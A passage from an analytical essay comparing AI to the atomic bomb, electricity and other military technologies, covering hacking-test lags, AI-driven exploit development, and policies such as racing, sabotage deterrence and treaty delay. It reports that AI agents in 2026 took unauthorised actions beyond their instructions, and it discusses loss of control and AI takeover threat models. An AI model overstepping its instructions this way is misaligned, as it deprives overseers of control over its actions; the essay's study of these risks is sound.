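| Open models, October 2025 | General | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open models, May 2026 | General | 4 | Epoch AI |
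| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 | AISI |
| Open models, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 | The Decoder |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Soviet Union, 1949 | Atomic bomb | 49 | Dates of first tests |

It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI measured lags of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap narrowed. But it warned that this did not show whether open models would match the jumps of spring 2026. Kimi K3's results suggest that they had not by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the newest models on hacking, although the model's general score was only about four months behind. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training one model on the answers of another, may partly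 explain the difference. If so, a distilled model can score close to the original on common tests and still be much weaker at the hardest military tasks.

All of these lags are far shorter than the bomb's. At ten times the normal pace of military progress, a six-month lead would amount to only 4.5 technology-years by the calculation used for the Gulf War. If the leader's AI were speeding up its own development, the same six months could bring a larger advantage, but the ECI shows no sign of such a speed-up so far.

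Published models can also make a lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Epoch's table of general scores has no entry for it. The steady trend of 14 points a year that Epoch calculated from the table therefore leaves out the model behind one of the largest recorded jumps in hacking. Some commentators also thought that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they had seen results for an early version. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A foreign government that relied on published results could make the same mistake. Epoch also notes that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively for well-known tests, which would hide part of the gap. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, so it may have slightly underrated them.

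A state that has copied a model still needs chips to run it, though a single attack costs very little. One long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 10,000 attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost less than half a million dollars. But more computing makes the same model more capable. In the Lyptus study, letting GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens (fragments of text) per task instead of two million increased the length of the tasks it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase is equivalent to ten months of progress. A state with plenty of chips and a model six months out of date might therefore do better than a rival with the newest model and a fifth of the computing per task. The situation was roughly similar in 1949, when the Soviet Union had the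 design for the bomb but the United States had 170 weapons.

### From access to fighting power

Companies that wanted to use AI to find flaws in their own software had much less to change than factories adopting electricity. Anthropic offered the partners who got Mythos Preview in April 2026 up to $100 million in free use. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded in the products of 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the newest models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

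Some of that surge probably came from the extra spending, because older models might have found many of the same flaws if they had been run as much. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Still, these organisations put a new AI to serious use within weeks. They already had the programmers, the code and the procedures for fixing it, so their experience is a poor guide to how fast an army will adopt AI.

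Finding a software flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Developers of open-source software publish their changes, so an attacker can read the fix and work out what was wrong. If that takes two days and the update takes four weeks to reach everybody, the attacker has 26 days to exploit a flaw that someone else found. Britain's lead in dreadnoughts similarly came from building them faster than other countries that already had the idea.

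Most attackers have not done much with such tools so far. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests and that its release caused no cyber catastrophe. Their comparison of the two models was partly out of date, but the absence of a catastrophe is evidence that a powerful tool can be available for months without visibly changing how people attack each other.

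To benefit from an exploit, a military also has to know which of the enemy's computers matter, keep its access secret until needed, and attack when its other forces can take advantage. Contracts, user numbers and official AI strategies are weak evidence about American or Chinese fighting power, just as counts of French tanks and lorries were in 1940. Better evidence would be whether units with AI beat equally skilled units without it in exercises, or whether headquarters had changed who makes which decisions. The ECI and the hacking tests measure neither, so they don't show whether Ding and Dafoe are right about the long delay, or whether Horowitz is right that the strongest militaries will be slow to change.

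### Unauthorised action and strategy

In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. This weakens the assumption, shared by the comparisons with the bomb and electricity, that AI is simply a tool. It is not enough to liken the agents to conquistadors, because an agent can exceed its instructions while completing a task without having any plan beyond that task.

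Cortés pursued one aim for 28 months, from his landing in Mexico to the fall of Tenochtitlan. At ordinary working hours that is about 4,600 hours, some 230 times the 20 hours an expert would need for The Last Ones. That gap is about eight doublings. If the length of task AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, AI would close the gap in roughly three years. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and the comparison makes AI look closer to matching Cortés than it is. In the simulation, people gave the model its goal and its way into the network, and no one defended the network. Cortés had to find allies, judge which of them would betray him and recover after losing most of what he had gained, and the length of a hacking task does not measure those abilities.

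### Predictions and evidence

The last column of the table marks the predictions that the data cannot yet decide.

| Comparison | Prediction for AI | Evidence to late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A huge jump with little warning | General ability rose steadily; exploit development jumped about seven months ahead | Against, so far |
| Atomic bomb | The first version works at once | Many weaker models came before the strong ones | Against |
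| Atomic bomb | One owner for years | Open models follow in about three to seven months | Against for published models; undecided for secret ones |
| Conquistadors | A small actor wins by directing other people's forces | Unauthorised actions by agents, which fall far short of a campaign | Undecided |
| *Dreadnought* | A new design devalues existing forces | Hacking tests on undefended networks | Undecided |
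| Gulf War | A short lead in AI becomes decades of lead in weapons | No sign in the ECI of AI speeding up its own progress; no measure of weapons development | Undecided |
| Electricity | Broad military effects after decades | Software companies used new models within weeks; the tests do not cover armed forces | Undecided |
| Combustion engine | Slow spread, then a sudden victory | One skill moved ahead of a steady general trend | Undecided, though the pattern fits |

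## What each comparison has been used to recommend

It is still unclear whether most of these comparisons hold, but governments have to choose policies anyway. People who compare AI to the atomic bomb have proposed both a crash programme to build AGI and a plan to sabotage such programmes. People who compare it to electricity want the United States to concentrate on using the AI it already has.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

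In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2024 Report to Congress*, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. This was the first of the ten recommendations it considered most important, and all 12 members approved the report. The Commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI suppliers a top priority rating. It defined AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is much the same as superintelligence.

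The chapter that makes the case for a Manhattan Project, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, argues that whichever country leads in key technologies, particularly those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, similarly said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift that balance. He is right, but his point supports being the first to use AI well rather than the first to build AGI. Prussia exploited the railway and Germany the tank, though neither country had invented them. The chapter also cites higher productivity, new products, and military uses such as unmanned vehicles and data processing, much as defence analysts do when they describe a general-purpose technology. A Manhattan Project makes sense only if AGI would also bring a sudden change that a rival could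 not match in time.

Donald Trump later used the comparison for a different purpose, to promote the use of AI in scientific research. His executive order of 24 November 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Launching the Genesis Mission*, called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) cited the Apollo programme instead. The order told the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform for researchers. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform, in fields from advanced manufacturing to nuclear fusion, and 270 days to try to get the platform working on one of them.

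The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American science, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). It has no single weapon to build and no rival to beat to it, so it is closer to a plan for electrifying laboratories than to a bomb project. It also lacks the Manhattan Project's funding. Scientific American pointed out that the order creating the Mission set no budget and came after massive cuts to federal research grants. Spending the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did would take roughly $300 billion today. But because the Mission is so general, it could be useful even if AI never produces anything like the bomb.

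AI companies have also encouraged the idea of a race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day bought a full page in *The Washington Post* to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Lawfare reports that politicians often cite the race as a reason for light regulation, as Senator Ted Cruz did in May 2025. This argument has the urgency of the Manhattan Project but omits the government control, since the government owned the bomb and kept nearly everything about it secret.

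### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, they say, it would have to improve military power extremely fast and overcome nuclear deterrence. They then argue that if both things are true, racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

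1. *War.* A rival that understood what was coming would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, by hacking or with conventional weapons, and hope that the fighting stayed limited.
2. *Loss of control.* An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, and a race leaves less time to make it safe.
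3. *Concentrated power.* The people who controlled such an AI could dominate their own country as well as its enemies, so a democracy might win the race and stop being one.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, the state might keep the project secret, or its rivals might think they could win. The original Manhattan Project was largely hidden from Germany and Japan, and neither could have bombed its factories, but a programme that Congress debates in public has no such protection. They add that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave China and Russia reason to worry in 2024 when he wrote of AI bringing democracies an "eternal 1991". By September 2026 Amodei was calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", as Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Good News and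 Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that both hold back, and it races only if it expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, a state does best by racing, whatever the other does. The invented scores below show the difference.

| What a state and its rival do | Its score in a trust dilemma | Its score in a prisoner's dilemma |
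|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half, so inspections that reassure each side could be enough to prevent a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 3*p* + 1, which is always more than the 3*p* from holding back, so an agreement would also need penalties for cheating.

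The argument depends on the second row, where a state wins alone. Katzke and Futerman think this is worse than mutual restraint, because the winner could lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. A government confident that it could control the AI would disagree, and a dictator might not mind the concentration of power. Katzke and Futerman also expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI fairly easily. That seems optimistic, because the most capable AI systems so far have come from companies that sell them to the public.

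Their argument is much better as an objection to racing than as evidence that cooperation would work. It raises a problem for the Commission whether AGI's effects would be decisive or gradual. If they would be decisive, rivals have a reason to attack the programme. If they would be gradual, rivals could probably keep up, as Katzke and Futerman say, citing Ding and Dafoe, and there is much less reason for a crash programme. Katzke and Futerman do not oppose a state trying to stay generally ahead in technology, which it could still do.

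### Deterrence by sabotage

In the same year as his advertisement, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recount in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the paper argued that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance. The sabotage might range from secretly corrupting the AI's training to bombing data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that stabilising measures could turn the urge to sabotage into deterrence.

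MAIM depends more on intelligence agencies than its Cold War model did. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to discover a dangerous project before it succeeds, and the United States learned of the first Soviet bomb only after the test. The state also has to decide when a project has become dangerous. If AI progress is gradual, no obvious event marks that point, and a mistake could mean bombing an ordinary commercial data centre. If progress is as sudden as it was with the bomb, there may be no time to act. The scheme would therefore work best if superintelligence were decisive but arrived slowly enough for intelligence agencies to track, a combination that neither comparison describes.

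The plan also includes nonproliferation, to keep AI that could be used as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue groups. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the op-ed version in Time, calls for more American chip-making. Kahn and Horowitz (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that the nuclear framework inflates expectations of AI and distracts from practical rules for each sector. The short lag between the leading models and open-weight ones partly supports their objection. A government can guard uranium for decades, but it may be able to keep an AI capability from spreading for only months unless it also stops companies from publishing their models.

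Schmidt used more than one comparison. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes an op-ed in which he and Selina Xu argued that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI. That argument need not contradict MAIM, since a government can plan for a disaster without making it the centre of its policy.

### Putting existing AI to use

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Horowitz and Kahn use the comparison with electricity to argue that the United States should treat the AI race as "a marathon, not a sprint". Researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the finish line would be. No single country or company captured the market for electricity, either. The German engineer Nikolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford first dominated the car market because it was better at production.

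They want the American government to

- train public employees to use AI, and to notice when they are trusting it too much;
- modernise its computers and data, which would probably cost billions of dollars over a few years, especially at the Pentagon;
- give university researchers the computing power they need to work on AI safety and efficiency;
- use AI widely itself, so that private firms can see how to do it.

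The last of these matters because many firms' pilot projects never reach production. Horowitz and Kahn cite industry surveys in which 88 per cent did not. They think China may already be ahead in adopting robots, and say its government wants widespread use of AI in particular industries by 2027. Another reason to concentrate on use is that owning the best model is worth less if good ones are cheap and easy to get. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, in 2025 the most popular model on Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month, and Chinese models performed almost as well as American ones for about a tenth of the price.

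Ding and Dafoe's theory leads to similar advice, but with more emphasis on education. A government that accepted it would train large numbers of ordinary engineers before spending more on a few elite laboratories.

Some of the evidence in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* is now out of date. Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the best models still had many of their 2022 problems, including shallow reasoning, but within a year models were completing simulated attacks on company networks. Their expectation of steady improvement has been more accurate, since general ability has risen in nearly a straight line.

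The Ford example is also less reassuring in war than in business. A car company that comes second can still make money, but France lost its independence when it was defeated in 1940. AI-risk writers can go further and argue that wide adoption would be no defence against a rival with superintelligence, because a well-trained civil service could not protect nuclear missiles from an AI that knew how to disable them.

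Horowitz and Kahn partly anticipate this. They do not want officials to stop thinking about AGI, and they point out that support for research, chips and electricity supply would also bring more advanced AI closer. But they call the race for AGI a race "toward a myth", and they offer no plan for what to do if a rival suddenly achieves AGI.

### Delaying superintelligence

A state gains little from winning the race to build advanced AI if it then loses control of it. People who fear an AI takeover therefore tend to want everyone to slow down. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

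Axios' *First look* describes a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries advance slowly instead of racing in secret. The companies would have to be open about everything except their models' weights, the learned numbers that make them work. The deal would also forbid using AI systems to rapidly automate their own development, and each side would be able to disable the other's newest computers if the deal broke down.

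Axios's account of the argument for *Plan A* mentions no historical analogy. Kokotajlo and his colleagues rely on what they call "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare's podcast explains as testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work. This avoids misleading comparisons, but a detailed story can also be wrong about how governments behave, and past cases are the main way to check it. One obvious case is the Baruch Plan, which Stalin refused partly because other countries would have outvoted him, whereas *Plan A* gives each side leverage over the other. The plan would also make it harder for an AI to find allies as Cortés did, because the AI would have less to offer China or the United States if the two governments trusted each other more and could both inspect it.

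Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo answered that he wants the growth too, but that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that if the danger is not real, a delay would hold back useful inventions and make the world worse with no benefit. Hattiangadi and colleagues reject warnings of an imminent AGI apocalypse as "spurious", but they also dislike the race because they consider reckless expansion in pursuit of AGI a bigger threat.

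The plan's biggest problem may be a lack of time. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project said that an intelligence explosion now looked likely in 2027, which would leave very little time to negotiate a treaty. That month it also proposed smaller steps, such as verified disclosure of how companies divide up their computing power.

### Which mistake would cost more?

A government does not have to think the bomb is the better comparison in order to prepare for it. Let *p* be the chance that AI turns out like the bomb, *B* the cost of being unprepared if it does, and *E* the cost of preparing for a bomb and getting electricity. Preparing is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*E*, which means that

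*p* > *E*/(*B* + *E*).

If the loss that preparing would prevent is 20 times the expense of preparing, then preparing makes sense whenever the chance of that loss is above about 5 per cent. Since the loss might include national independence, AI-risk writers can argue that even a small chance justifies preparing.

But this treats *E* as only wasted money and effort, and racing could do far more harm than that. Rivals respond to what they believe about AI, so an American race could start a war even if superintelligence proved impossible. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that people who warned that AGI was near, hoping to slow it down, have only accelerated it. Someone who takes the bomb comparison seriously could also favor racing, sabotage or delay, which can each fail in different ways, and the calculation does not help choose among them.

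| Policy | If AI is like the bomb | If AI is like electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Race for superintelligence | Possible dominance, with a risk of war or loss of control | Less money and talent for adoption, and alarmed rivals |
| Threaten sabotage | Could stop a rival, if spies find the project in time | Possible attacks on ordinary data centres |
| Spread existing AI widely | Little protection from a sudden lead | Probably the best of the four |
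| Delay superintelligence by treaty | More time to make it safe, if everyone complies | Some benefits arrive years late |

A country that neglects AI adoption would usually have longer to correct its mistake than one surprised by a rival's superintelligence. But it might not use that time, just as France failed to before 1940. This risk is a reason not to let preparations for superintelligence crowd out everything else.

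### What makes sense either way

More chips and electricity would help both a crash programme and wide adoption. The Commission, Hendrycks and his co-authors, and Horowitz and Kahn all support investment in chips, electricity or both. The AI Futures Project would want limits on how companies used the extra computing power, and Hattiangadi and colleagues would probably object to much of the construction.

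Protecting model weights is cheaper and less controversial. If AI is like the bomb, a thief could quickly wipe out the leader's advantage. Even if it is like electricity, a stolen model could give attackers new hacking tools before companies had repaired their software. Aschenbrenner wants much tighter security at American laboratories, and Kokotajlo, who otherwise demands openness, would keep weights secret. His plan would still publish training methods, so a rival with enough chips might be able to rebuild a model without stealing it. Defence analysts who expect the technology to spread anyway have less reason to prioritise protecting weights, but little reason to oppose it.

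Governments also need to know how their rivals are using AI. Horowitz and Kahn's advice depends on this, because they think the United States could fall behind China in adoption while still producing better models. People worried about a sudden lead need some of the same information. The first visible sign of a race might be a Chinese or American company moving most of its computing power from serving customers to AI research, which the disclosures proposed by the AI Futures Project could reveal. Military adoption is harder to observe, because an analyst would have to find out which units had changed how they train and fight.
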